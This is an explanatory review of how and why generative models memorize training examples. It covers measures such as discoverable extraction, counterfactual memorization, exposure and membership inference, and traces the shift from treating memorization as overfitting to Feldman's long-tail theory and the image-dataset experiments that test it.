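# Which training examples generative models memorize, and why atypical ones are at risk

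## What it means for a generative model to memorize a training example

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or other material after training on a large collection of examples. Most of its output matches no single training example, but a language model can continue a passage from its training data word for word, and an image model can reproduce a training photograph with little more than added grain. Researchers call this memorization. It concerns copyright owners and anyone whose personal details appear on a web page that a developer has collected.

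In the technical sense, a model has memorized a training example when it holds information about that example that it could not have inferred from the rest of the data. Extraction means getting the model to output the example, exactly or nearly so. A model may hold much more than anyone can extract, so there are two separate questions: which properties of an example predict that a model memorizes it, and which predict that the model outputs it. Researchers have studied both since about 2017, and some of their findings look contradictory only because they measured different things.

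### Repeated, atypical, predictable

Four invented texts from a web-scale training set help distinguish the measures. One is a standard software licence that appears thousands of times. The other three appear once each: a page that counts from "Item 4001" to "Item 4400", a local newspaper's report of a bakery fire, and a contact page with the phone number of a woman whose name appears nowhere else in the set.

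| Text | Copies | Atypical? | Predictable from other data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software licence | Thousands | No | Only from its own copies |
| Counting page | One | No | Yes, almost entirely |
| News report | One | Slightly: ordinary prose, particular details | Grammar and stock phrases, but not names and figures |
| Unique name with phone number | One | Yes | The layout, but not the digits |

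People easily confuse these properties. Rare text can be predictable. The counting page is exactly as rare as the contact page, but any competent model can finish it. "Predictable" here means that a model could complete the text after training on everything except the text and its copies. Excluding the copies makes the licence unpredictable, because nobody could reconstruct it from a general knowledge of legal English. "Atypical" is the loosest term. It means unlike most of the training data, and each study measures this differently.

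*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sorts the passages that one family of language models reproduces in a similar way. A passage counts as recited if the training data holds at least six duplicates of it, as reconstructed if it follows a simple repeating or incrementing template, and as recollected otherwise. The licence would count as recited and the counting page as reconstructed. The bakery report and the phone number, if a model reproduced them, would both count as recollected, so the scheme does not separate an ordinary text that appears once from a strange one.

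### How the two kinds of model learn

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. During training, an algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that actually comes next and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that token a little more probable. The procedure does not distinguish general patterns from particular facts. Learning grammar reduces the training error, and so does learning the digits of someone's phone number.

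To generate text, the software picks a token, appends it and repeats. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, often from the 40 likeliest. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

p(continuation) = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(last token)

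Suppose the phone number on the contact page has seven digits, one token each. A model trained without that page gives each correct digit a probability of about 0.1, so the full number has probability 0.1⁷, or one in ten million. Suppose that training on the page raises six of the correct digits to 0.8 and the remaining one to 0.3, while a wrong digit in that position gets 0.5. The full number now has probability 0.8⁶ × 0.3, about 0.079, or roughly one in thirteen. Longer continuations need much higher probabilities per token to be this likely. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, point out that 50 tokens at 90% each have a combined probability of only about 0.5%.

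Image models of the diffusion type learn to remove noise. As Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, describe it, each training step takes a clean image x, draws random noise ε and mixes the two:

noisy image = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

Here a runs from 1 (a clean image) down to 0 (pure noise). The network receives the mixture and predicts the noise, and training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise and applies the network many times, removing some noise at each step. Many of these models also take a caption, which steers the result.

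On a finite training set, the exact best solution to this task averages the training images, weighting each by how likely it is to be the source of the noisy picture. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) shows that with this solution, the process can end only on a training image. Real networks usually stop well short of that solution. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues trained models on sets of 128 to 32,768 small photographs of faces. They counted a generated face as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. Picture quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps whatever the size of the set, but copying began after roughly 300 steps per training image, so larger sets left a longer period in which the models produced good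 new faces.

### Measuring what comes out

The most common test for language models is discoverable memorization, in which the model receives the opening of a training text and must continue it verbatim for a set number of tokens. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) used greedy decoding and required the next 50 tokens, about 25 English words, to match exactly. A common version also uses a 50-token prompt, though Prashanth and colleagues used 32 tokens for both the prompt and the continuation. Longer prompts produce more matches. In a sample that Carlini and colleagues weighted towards repeated passages, a model with 6 billion parameters correctly completed 33% of passages from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450.

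Discoverable memorization assumes that the tester has the training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) contrast it with extractable memorization, where an attacker without the data has to find a prompt that makes the model produce a training example. They also required a match of 50 tokens. Apart from direct quotations, news articles written after a large training set was assembled shared no run longer than 25 tokens with it, and the researchers doubled that figure to be safe.

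The licence easily passes the discoverable test. The counting page also passes, which shows a weakness of the test, because the model may have learned nothing from that page except how to count. When Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on a different dataset, it completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a model of similar size that had trained on them. GPT-2 mostly completed number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. Later studies address this problem by comparing training text with matched text from outside the training data. The bakery report would probably fail the test, since 50 exact tokens of names and quotations are hard to reproduce after one exposure. The contact page fails in the invented case because greedy decoding gets one digit wrong.

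That failure is an artefact of decoding, and probabilistic extraction removes it. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, call a text (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n independent tries from the same prompt produce it at least once with probability p or more. If a single try succeeds with probability q, the number of tries must satisfy

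n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

The phone number has a q of 0.079, so 29 tries give a 90% chance of generating it. The token probabilities determine q, so nobody has to run the tries. Hayes and colleagues found a real passage that behaves like the invented number. The model matched 36 tokens of the true continuation but ranked the correct next token second, so greedy decoding chose the wrong token and diverged from the passage. Sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at each step produced the full passage 16.2% of the time.

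Under this measure, the licence and the counting page score close to 1, while the bakery report and the phone number get small probabilities instead of simply failing. A researcher still has to choose a cut-off. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues counted a 50-token continuation as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which corresponds to an average of about 87% per token. A few language models generate text by diffusion instead of token by token, and *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) starts from the same definition for them.

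Generated images almost never match training images pixel for pixel, so the test for memorization measures the distance between them. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* counts an image as extracted if its average pixel difference from a training image, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls below a threshold. When prompted with the name "Ann Graham Lotz", the image model Stable Diffusion produced an image at a distance of 0.031 from a training photograph of her. A recognizable picture of Barack Obama did not count, because every training image was more than 0.3 away. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, make the same distinction with pictures of Darth Vader in a bike accident in Telford, which are not memorized because no training image shows that scene. The test is deliberately strict, so it misses looser copying, and a new picture of a real person can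 still harm that person's privacy.

### Comparing models with and without the example

Output tests cannot show where a model's ability to complete a text came from. Counterfactual memorization goes at that directly, by measuring how much better models do on an example when it was in their training data than when it was left out. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it as

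mem(x) = average score on x of models trained with x − average score on x of models trained without x

Their score is the share of tokens for which the model's top choice is correct. To estimate the averages, they trained 400 models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents, so that every document was in the training data of some models but not others.

Counterfactual memorization ranks the four texts differently. The licence is the text the model reproduces most reliably, but it scores near zero. Models trained without one copy of it still have thousands of others, so the averages with and without that copy are both near 1. The counting page also scores near zero, because models learn to count from other pages. Training on the bakery report might raise the share of its tokens that models get right from 45% to 60%, a score of 0.15. On the digits of the phone number, a model trained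 with the page gets six of seven right and a model trained without it gets about one in ten, a score of roughly 0.76. The licence's score depends on whether "the example" means one copy or all of them, since a model trained without any copies would be unable to reproduce it.

*SoK* (Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis, 2023), a survey of the many definitions of memorization, treats this difference as the formal one: the influence of an example on the model's prediction of that same example. It distinguishes memorization from overfitting, the gap between a model's performance on training data and on new data, because that gap is an average over the whole dataset and cannot identify any one memorized example. Scoring training data this way requires training hundreds of copies of the model, which nobody does for large commercial models.

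Membership inference tries to tell whether a given example was in a finished model's training data. The strongest attacks train many reference models, some with the example and some without, and check which group the finished model resembles. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) did this with more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters. When each model had made a single pass over a training set of the usual size for its number of parameters, the attack rated a random training example as more likely to be in the training data than a random outside example less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The bakery report and the contact page could leave a detectable signal, but the counting page and a single copy of the licence would leave almost none.

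They then compared membership with extraction. Of the 1,000 examples that the attack rated most likely to be training data for one model, 713 were. None could practically be extracted, since even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 tries for a 90% chance of generating it. This is only one small model, but it shows that a text can leave a trace in a model without the model being at all likely to generate it.

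Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, argue that most of these scores, along with the "exposure" score that ranks a planted secret among decoys, share one core. Each compares the probability that a model gives to a text with the probability from some reference, and the choice of reference decides what counts as memorization. Against random guessing, even ordinary grammar looks memorized. Their own reference is a second model, trained in the same way on the other half of the data:

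advantage = log p(text under the model) − log p(text under the reference)

The licence has copies in both halves, so its two terms cancel, as they do for the counting page. The phone number is in only one half, and its advantage in the invented example is about 1.9 per digit, using natural logarithms.

They also ran an experiment to isolate the effect of predictability. They further trained language models on invented files about job applicants, each with a "portal number" computed from six details in the file by an unstated rule. They made the rule harder while keeping the files the same. At test time they removed the file, left only the applicant's name and application number, and checked how well several scores separated applicants in the training data from others. When the rule was easy, the models learned it and had memorized almost nothing by the time error on held-out data was lowest.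 When the rule was too hard to learn, the models could reduce their error only by tying each number to its applicant, and they memorized more at every such level of difficulty. All the files were equally rare, so rarity cannot explain the difference.

### Held in the model, or likely to come out

Cooper and Grimmelmann say that memorization occurs during training and is located in the model's parameters. What the model later outputs also depends on the prompt, the decoding method and any filters the developer has added. For instance, limiting prompt length may reduce how much training text reaches users, but it doesn't change the parameters. They loosely compare this to Google Books, whose database holds every scanned page even though Google leaves one complete page in ten out of its search previews.

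Memorized text can still be hard to extract. Suppose training had raised the phone number's probability only from one in ten million to one in ten thousand. A thousandfold rise is good evidence that the model stored some information about the number, but a user who already knew the right prompt would need about 23,000 tries for a 90% chance of seeing it. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore reserve "extractable" for text that is both demonstrably memorized and obtainable within a realistic number of tries. They measured memorization and extractability for *The Da Vinci Code* in Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's open language model. By their test, which used a newer book by the same author as the baseline for predictable prose, the model had memorized 68.5% of the novel. With 100,000 tries per passage, a user could expect to extract 12.3%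 of the novel word for word.

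## Up to 2019: memorization as a sign of overfitting

Until about 2017, most machine-learning researchers treated memorization as the opposite of generalization, which is good performance on new data. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski et al., 2017) describes the traditional view that a model with more parameters than training examples can memorize each example, and will then overfit and do badly on new data. Researchers watched for overfitting by keeping some data out of training. When a model overfits, its error on the training data keeps falling, while its error on the held-out data falls at first and then starts to rise. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu et al., 2018) gives a typical case, a large language model trained on a small dataset, which reached this turning point on its sixteenth pass through the data.

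Several methods reduce overfitting. Early stopping ends training when error on new data starts to rise. Regularization methods make it harder for a model to fit its training data too closely. For example, weight decay penalizes large parameters, dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each step, and data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, such as crops. If memorization were only a result of overfitting, these methods would prevent it too, and a model that did equally well on training data and new data would have memorized very little.

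### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, took standard sets of labelled photographs and replaced every label with a random one, so that a picture of a frog might carry the label "truck". Nothing a network learned from such labels could help it with new pictures. They kept the networks and the training settings the same. These are their results for networks of the Inception type, without regularization:

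| Training set | Labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (50,000 images, 10 classes) | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR10 | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet (1.3 million images, 1,000 classes) | True | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet | Random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

The networks learned almost all of the random labels, though they then did no better than guessing on new images. They could even fit images made of random pixels. When only some of the CIFAR10 labels were random, the networks fitted the whole training set and still did better than chance on new images, though their accuracy fell steadily as the share of random labels grew. So a single network could learn a general pattern and also memorize the exceptions to it.

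Theorists usually explained generalization by simplicity. If a model is too simple to fit noise but fits its training data, it must have found a real pattern. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the random-label result undermines this argument. If the networks were effectively simple, they could not have fit the random training labels, but they did fit them.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with only 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n examples, where each example consists of d numbers. Their construction places the examples at separate points along a line and gives each one a unit that outputs zero for every earlier point. Setting the units' weights in order along the line then fits each example without changing the output for earlier ones. For CIFAR10, cropped as in their experiments, 2n + d is about 102,000, far fewer than the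 Inception network's 1.65 million parameters.

Regularization helped but did not explain the difference. On ImageNet, using all three methods raised accuracy on new images from 59.80% to 77.84%, but the unregularized network was already far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. With dropout and weight decay, the network still fitted 91% of the random labels. Stopping training at the best point would have raised the unregularized network's ImageNet accuracy to about 63%, but early stopping brought no benefit on CIFAR10.

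"Memorization" in these experiments means learning an arbitrary label for an image. The networks were classifiers, and nobody tried to recover the images from them. The experiments show that networks can memorize noise, but they leave open whether networks memorize when trained on ordinary data.

### Simple patterns first

Arpit and colleagues took up that second point by training 100 networks for one pass each, from different starting points, and recording which examples each network got right. With real images, the networks largely agreed on which were easy and which were hard. With random-noise images, all were about equally hard, as expected if a network has to learn each one separately. When some of the real images had random labels, accuracy on held-out data peaked and then declined, because the networks learned the shared patterns first and the arbitrary labels later.

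This restored support for part of the older view, because if networks fit noise last, early stopping should prevent them from fitting most of it. Arpit and colleagues also found that dropout could limit accuracy on random labels without hurting performance on real data, though Zhang and colleagues had shown that networks trained with dropout can still fit random labels.

They also calculated how strongly each training example affected the network's average error later in training. Nearly every example had a large effect when the data were random, but only some did when the data were real. They concluded that networks probably do not memorize real data, or at least not in the way they memorize noise. But the result is consistent with networks learning a minority of real examples individually.

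### Planted secrets and the exposure measure

*The Secret Sharer* extended the question to models that generate text. Carlini and colleagues added a single sentence containing a social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news. They trained a small network of about 600,000 parameters on this text to predict one character at a time, and stopped when error on held-out text was lowest. When given the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits, the model completed the number by greedy decoding.

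To measure the effect, they planted random sequences, which they called canaries, in the training text. A typical one was "The random number is" followed by nine random digits. General knowledge doesn't help predict random digits, so if the model assigns a higher probability to the planted number than to other numbers in the same format, the difference must come from training on it. This avoids the problem of predictable text, such as a page that counts upwards, which a model can complete without having memorized it.

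The measure, called exposure, ranks the planted sequence among all the sequences that the researchers could have planted instead. Rank 1 is the sequence to which the model gives the highest probability. Then

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

Nine digits allow a billion candidates, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. Suppose the planted number ranks 125 millionth. Since log₂ of 125 million is about 26.9, its exposure is 29.9 − 26.9 = 3. Each further point of exposure halves the rank, and so halves the number of guesses that someone working down the model's list would need:

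| Rank among a billion candidates | Exposure |
|---|---|
| 500,000,000 (the middle of the list) | 1 |
| 125,000,000 | 3 |
| About 3,900,000 | 8 |
| 1 | 29.9 |

In one model, the planted number, 281265017, ranked first. The runner-up, 281265117, differed by one digit and was about fifteen times less likely. Greedy decoding from "The random number is" still would not have produced the planted number, because the model's most likely first digit was 0. Exposure therefore measures how much a model has memorized a sequence, not how readily it generates that sequence.

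Scoring a billion candidates is slow, so Carlini and colleagues usually scored a sample, fitted a smooth curve to the results and estimated what share of candidates would score better than the planted one. Exposure estimated this way can exceed the true maximum of 29.9. They also wrote a search program that extends the most probable partial sequences first. It found a fully memorized number after about 100,000 queries to the model instead of a billion. The search always succeeded when estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. To use it, an attacker must know the format of the secret and be able to see the model's probabilities.

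### Memorization before overfitting

To find out when memorization begins, they trained a model on a tenth of the news text, with one planted number near the start, and estimated exposure after every training step. Exposure jumped each time the number appeared, then drifted, sometimes downwards, until the next pass. It was already 3 after one pass and reached 8 after three.

They then trained the model on a twentieth of the text so that it would soon overfit. Error on new text was lowest at the tenth pass. Exposure rose quickly until that pass. By then the planted number ranked first, and exposure rose no further during the next thirty passes. Early stopping would have ended training just as the model finished memorizing the number. On the older view, memorization should have grown fastest after that point.

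Regularization did not prevent memorization either. Weight decay reduced overfitting but had no effect on exposure, and neither did dropout at any rate that preserved accuracy. These results may be compatible with those of Arpit and colleagues, who measured how well networks fitted whole datasets of random labels, while *The Secret Sharer* measured memorization of one short string. Dropout may considerably slow the fitting of random labels and still leave a model enough capacity to memorize nine digits. The planted number still ranked first even when storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 32 made the model much smaller than the compressed training text, so limited capacity did not prevent memorization.

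Differential privacy did work. It caps each example's influence on the parameters and adds random noise during training, which limits how much any one example can change the model. With a setting so weak that its mathematical guarantee was meaningless, exposure fell from 31 to 2.8, and error on new text rose by less than 10%. With a strict setting, exposure fell to 1.1, about the level of a number that was never planted, but error rose by more than 40%.

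Real secrets gave similar results. Carlini and colleagues trained separate models on the emails of Enron employees who had sent credit card or social security numbers, and extracted three of the ten numbers they tested. But these models were small and passed over their data many times, so even a number that appeared once in the text was repeated during training. Google's Smart Compose, which completes sentences in emails, was trained on about a billion word sequences. A phrase planted once in that data was not measurably memorized, and one planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10.

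The evidence on early stopping is more mixed for image generators. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025), a diffusion model trained on 16,384 images produced good pictures and no copies when training stopped at the onset of copying. *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (2021) studied a different type of image generator, trained on handwritten digits, and scored how strongly each image was memorized by comparing models trained with and without it. The most memorized images already had high scores before training and test performance diverged. Early stopping can apparently prevent visible copying, but it may not prevent memorization.

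### Larger language models

The networks in *The Secret Sharer* were small even for their time. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022) again compared memorization with overfitting, using models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters. It counted a training token as memorized if it was the model's top choice given the text before it. By this measure, larger models generally memorized more of a 103-million-token set of Wikipedia articles before error on held-out text began to rise. Larger models also needed fewer passes through the set to memorize 90% of it.

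This is a much looser measure than exposure or verbatim recall. It includes every token that a model predicts correctly from general patterns in English, and larger models learn more of those patterns. Tirumala and colleagues acknowledge that it amounts to accuracy on the training text and doesn't account for duplicates. Even when models predicted most tokens correctly, the average unbroken run of correct tokens was far shorter than the average passage of 430 tokens. The larger models' higher scores before overfitting may therefore partly reflect better general prediction. Experiments with planted numbers had already shown memorization before overfitting without that ambiguity.

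Their other main finding was that a model with 355 million parameters learned nouns, proper names and numbers noticeably faster than verbs and adjectives. Tirumala and colleagues suggest that names and numbers work like an identifier that singles out one training passage. To test the idea, they put a unique document number in front of every passage, and a 125-million-parameter model memorized the text faster. Part of the gain came from adding the new numbers to the model's vocabulary, even before any passage used them, and using them brought a further gain. The experiment shows that an identifier can help a model memorize the text that follows it, but not that this is why models learn names and numbers early. Whatever the reason, the finding matters for privacy because personal details consist largely of names and numbers.

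They also measured forgetting by training a model once on a batch of held-out text and then returning to the ordinary data. Accuracy on the batch dropped quickly and then levelled off, staying higher in larger models. Some of the remaining accuracy again comes from general knowledge, because a model that had never seen the batch would also predict part of it.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) also finds that larger models forget less, but its results contradict the finding that they memorize faster. The study used a stricter test, exact recall of 32 tokens, on the Pythia family of open models. Within the first 1% of training, before the 1-billion-parameter model had mastered basic grammar, the passages it would eventually recall became easier for it to predict than comparable passages. This was true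 even of passages with at most five copies. But Pythia models saw their data only about once, so most of those passages would not yet have come up. They were probably easier to predict from the start, so the early difference is weak evidence about when memorization begins.

### Good averages and particular secrets

Some researchers had already distinguished privacy risk from overfitting. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) proved that overfitting is sufficient but not necessary for membership inference. *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (2018) then identified training records of models that behaved much the same on training data and new data. Its attack targeted outliers, which are records with an unusual influence on the model.

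The older view that memorization is a sign of overfitting nevertheless persisted for large language models, which train on so much text that they hardly overfit. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, quote a prediction submitted to the US patent office that any copying of a given work would be trivial. They tested GPT-2, whose error on its training text was only about 10% lower than on new text, and extracted more than 600 verbatim passages, including one with a person's name, address and phone number.

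A model can memorize some of its training text and still have nearly the same average error on training text and new text. Suppose it trains on a million passages and has an average error of 3 on both. If it then memorizes ten of the passages so well that their error falls to zero, its average training error drops by only 0.00003. The overfitting view also could not explain why a model would store random digits, which never help it predict new text, while its predictions of new text were still improving. The long-tail theory, which dates from 2019, began with the related question of whether accurate learning requires a model to memorize rare examples.

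## 2019 to 2020: why accurate learning may require memorizing rare examples

Image classifiers of the late 2010s often labelled 95–100% of their training pictures correctly but only 50–80% of new ones. To do so well in training, they must have memorized the labels of outliers and mislabelled pictures, which no general pattern predicts. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argued that such memorization can be necessary for accuracy, and isn't only a form of overfitting that a well-tuned algorithm would avoid. Some rare examples help a model with new cases, but an algorithm that sees each example once may be unable to tell them from those that don't, so it has to memorize both kinds to benefit from the useful ones.

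### Useful rare groups and outliers

Feldman treats each class of data as a mixture of subpopulations, which are groups of similar examples. Pictures of birds, for instance, include many species, each photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare. In a long-tailed distribution, the rare ones together make up a large share of the data. Subpopulations depend on which examples the algorithm represents as similar, so they may not match categories a person would name.

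One of Feldman's constructions shows the problem. In a version with 1,000 training examples and two possible labels, half of all cases come from 500 rare groups, and the other half come from 500,000 groups that are each a thousand times rarer. Each group has one label, and the other groups' labels don't help predict it.

| | Rare groups | Outlier groups |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 500 | 500,000 |
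| Share of all cases, per group | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Groups that appear exactly once in training | About 184 | About 500 |
| Accuracy gained by learning one group's label instead of guessing | 0.05 points | 0.00005 points |

The training set contains about 684 singletons, examples that are the only ones from their subpopulation. Only 27% of them come from the groups worth learning, and the other 500 or so are outliers. Each singleton appears once, with an arbitrary label, so the training data don't distinguish the useful ones from the outliers. Memorizing all the singletons raises accuracy by about 9 percentage points, and memorizing a random half raises it by about half as much. If the algorithm were given the subpopulation frequencies, it could skip all the outliers and lose almost no accuracy.

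The groups that matter most have a frequency of around 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. Such a group appears about once in training and should appear about once in another sample of the same size. The algorithm can learn a pattern from much more common groups because they have enough examples, and groups much rarer than 1/n hardly affect accuracy.

### The theorem

Feldman's label memorization is counterfactual memorization applied to a classifier:

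mem(x) = P(correct label for x, training with x) − P(correct label for x, training without x)

The probabilities are over the randomness in training. A score near 1 means the model gets the label right only because it trained on that example. The score measures memorization of the label, not the rest of the example.

The average score over a training set equals the expected gap between accuracy on training data and accuracy on new data. A classifier with a large gap must therefore have memorized many labels.

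The theorem assumes N kinds of example. Each kind's frequency is drawn at random from a list of possible frequencies, and the frequencies are then rescaled to add up to 1. A separate random process sets the labels, so a label carries no information about how common its kind is. The algorithm then receives n labelled examples.

Its expected error is a sum over all the kinds. Each kind contributes the probability that the model labels it wrongly, multiplied by its expected frequency given the training data. Because labels and frequencies are independent, that expected frequency depends only on how many times the kind appeared. For a kind that appeared once, it is

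τ₁ = E[α² (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind, and E is the average over possible values of α. The chance that a kind appears exactly once in n draws is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, the term in the denominator. The numerator has an extra factor of α, so τ₁ is the average frequency of the kinds that appear exactly once. In the example with 1,000 training examples, τ₁ is about 0.27/n.

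The best possible algorithm repeats the observed label for every kind it has seen and makes its best guess about the rest. Any other algorithm pays τ₁ for each singleton that it labels wrongly:

expected error ≥ optimal error + τ₁ × expected number of singletons not fitted

"Optimal error" is the lowest error that any algorithm could reach with the same information, and it may be far above zero. The full theorem has similar terms for kinds that appear more than once.

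### A worked example

Feldman applies the bound to a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, the most common kind is expected to appear about 4,400 times, the kind ranked around 4,400th once, and the rarest 0.09 times.

About 17% of the training examples are singletons, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. In other words, a kind that appeared once in training would on average appear 0.47 times in a second sample of the same size. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and the model has learned none of the singletons. It guesses their labels and is wrong nine times in ten:

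- singletons: 0.17 × 50,000 = 8,500
- singletons labelled wrongly: 8,500 × 0.9 = 7,650
- extra error: 7,650 × 0.47 / 50,000 ≈ 0.07

The model's error rate is therefore about 7 percentage points higher than the optimal algorithm's, which is about 15%. All of the optimal algorithm's errors are on kinds of examples that never appeared in training. With only two classes, a guess is right half the time, so the gap falls to about 4 points and the optimal error rate to 8.5%.

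Memorizing some singletons improves accuracy much more than memorizing others. Under the same assumptions, only about 960 of the 8,500 singletons come from kinds with an expected count of one or more, but they account for about 40% of the accuracy gained by memorizing all of them. An algorithm that could identify these singletons would get much of the benefit while memorizing only a ninth of the total.

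Limiting memorization also raises error more for some groups in a dataset than for others. Feldman considers ten-class problems with 5,000 kinds each and caps every memorization score at 0.5. The cap adds 1.5 percentage points of error with 50,000 examples and 3.5 points with 10,000, because more of the kinds appear only once in the smaller dataset. If a dataset combined two such groups, the same cap would add more than twice as much error for the smaller group. Differential privacy imposes such a cap.

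### What the theorem assumes

Feldman proves that if the data don't include enough kinds with frequencies near 1/n, ignoring every singleton adds almost no error, however many there are. Suppose that 25 groups, each making up 2% of cases, replaced the 500 rare groups in the example above. Each would appear about 20 times, and practically all the singletons would be outliers.

The algorithm must also be unable to predict a singleton's label from the other examples. If it can predict the label, it will fit the example without memorizing it. For this reason, a model that has already learned from a large amount of other data may need to memorize fewer labels, even if the new dataset has a long tail.

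Another difficulty is that almost no photograph appears twice. Feldman points out that changing any classifier's answers on only the training pictures would have practically no effect on its accuracy on new ones. Fitting a training picture therefore affects accuracy on new pictures only if it also changes the model's predictions for the rest of that picture's subpopulation. He calls this link coupling and makes the extra error from a missed singleton proportional to the coupling's strength. Coupling clearly holds for an algorithm that copies the label of the nearest training example, provided that each subpopulation is tightly clustered. Feldman also proves it for some linear classifiers on data with very many dimensions. He argues only that it is likely for neural networks, since they behave in some ways like both kinds of algorithm.

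The argument can still apply when some labels are wrong. If a singleton's observed label is more likely to be correct than any other label, the algorithm should fit it, although the expected benefit is smaller. So an accurate algorithm will memorize some wrong labels too. If a mislabelled picture belongs to a common group, however, the algorithm can infer the right label from the other examples, and memorizing the wrong one can do harm.

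The regularization results of Arpit and colleagues suggested that networks can do without memorization, which seems to contradict the theory. Feldman replies that nearly all of the regularized networks still fitted the real training labels almost perfectly, while their accuracy on new data was at most 78%, which means they had memorized many real labels. Only two of the regularization methods left training accuracy noticeably below perfect, at about 97%, and with those two, networks that were worse at fitting random labels were also worse on new data.

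### Looking for the long tail in image datasets

The theorem describes an idealized learning problem, and nobody can directly measure the subpopulation frequencies in a real dataset. Feldman and Zhang (2020) therefore tested the theorem's consequences in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. If the theory is right, networks should memorize many valid but atypical examples, and some of those should each improve accuracy on a few similar test examples.

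Measuring memorization by removing one example at a time would have taken millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 images. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 each on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits). Each ImageNet picture was in the training data of about 1,400 networks and absent from that of about 600. Its memorization score is the difference between the two groups' accuracy on it. The standard error of the ImageNet scores was at most about 0.05.

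About 32% of ImageNet training images had scores of at least 0.3. Images with scores near 0 looked typical of their class. Those with scores near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled, as the theory predicts. Few MNIST images had high scores, which also fits the theory, because handwritten digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples.

Feldman and Zhang then retrained networks without the memorized images. Removing the 32% of ImageNet with memorization scores of at least 0.3 reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points for a random 32%. This modest difference probably understates the value of the useful memorized images, because the memorized set also includes mislabelled pictures, whose removal should improve accuracy, and roughly a third of any random set is memorized too.

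The 3.4-point loss averages about 0.1/n per image removed, much less than the 0.47/n in the Zipf example. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because ImageNet may not follow a Zipf distribution and many of the images were only partly memorized. Still, the low average suggests that many memorized images contributed little on their own.

### Pairs of training and test images

Individual images provide the stronger evidence. Feldman and Zhang measured how much each training image changed the chance of labelling each test image correctly, again by comparing networks trained with and without that training image. They then looked for pairs from the same class in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and raised that chance by at least 15 percentage points.

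| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly linked pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in those pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images linked to only one training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

On ImageNet, 89% of the affected test images depended strongly on one training image. The theory predicts this for singletons, because a test image from a rare subpopulation should depend on the only training example from that subpopulation. In most pairs, the training and test images looked alike to a human viewer.

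A further test on CIFAR-100 measured how much the linked training images contributed to test accuracy. Removing these images, at most 1,015 of the 50,000 in the training set, lowered overall test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 linked test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. That drop accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall, so the removed images helped almost only with the test images linked to them.

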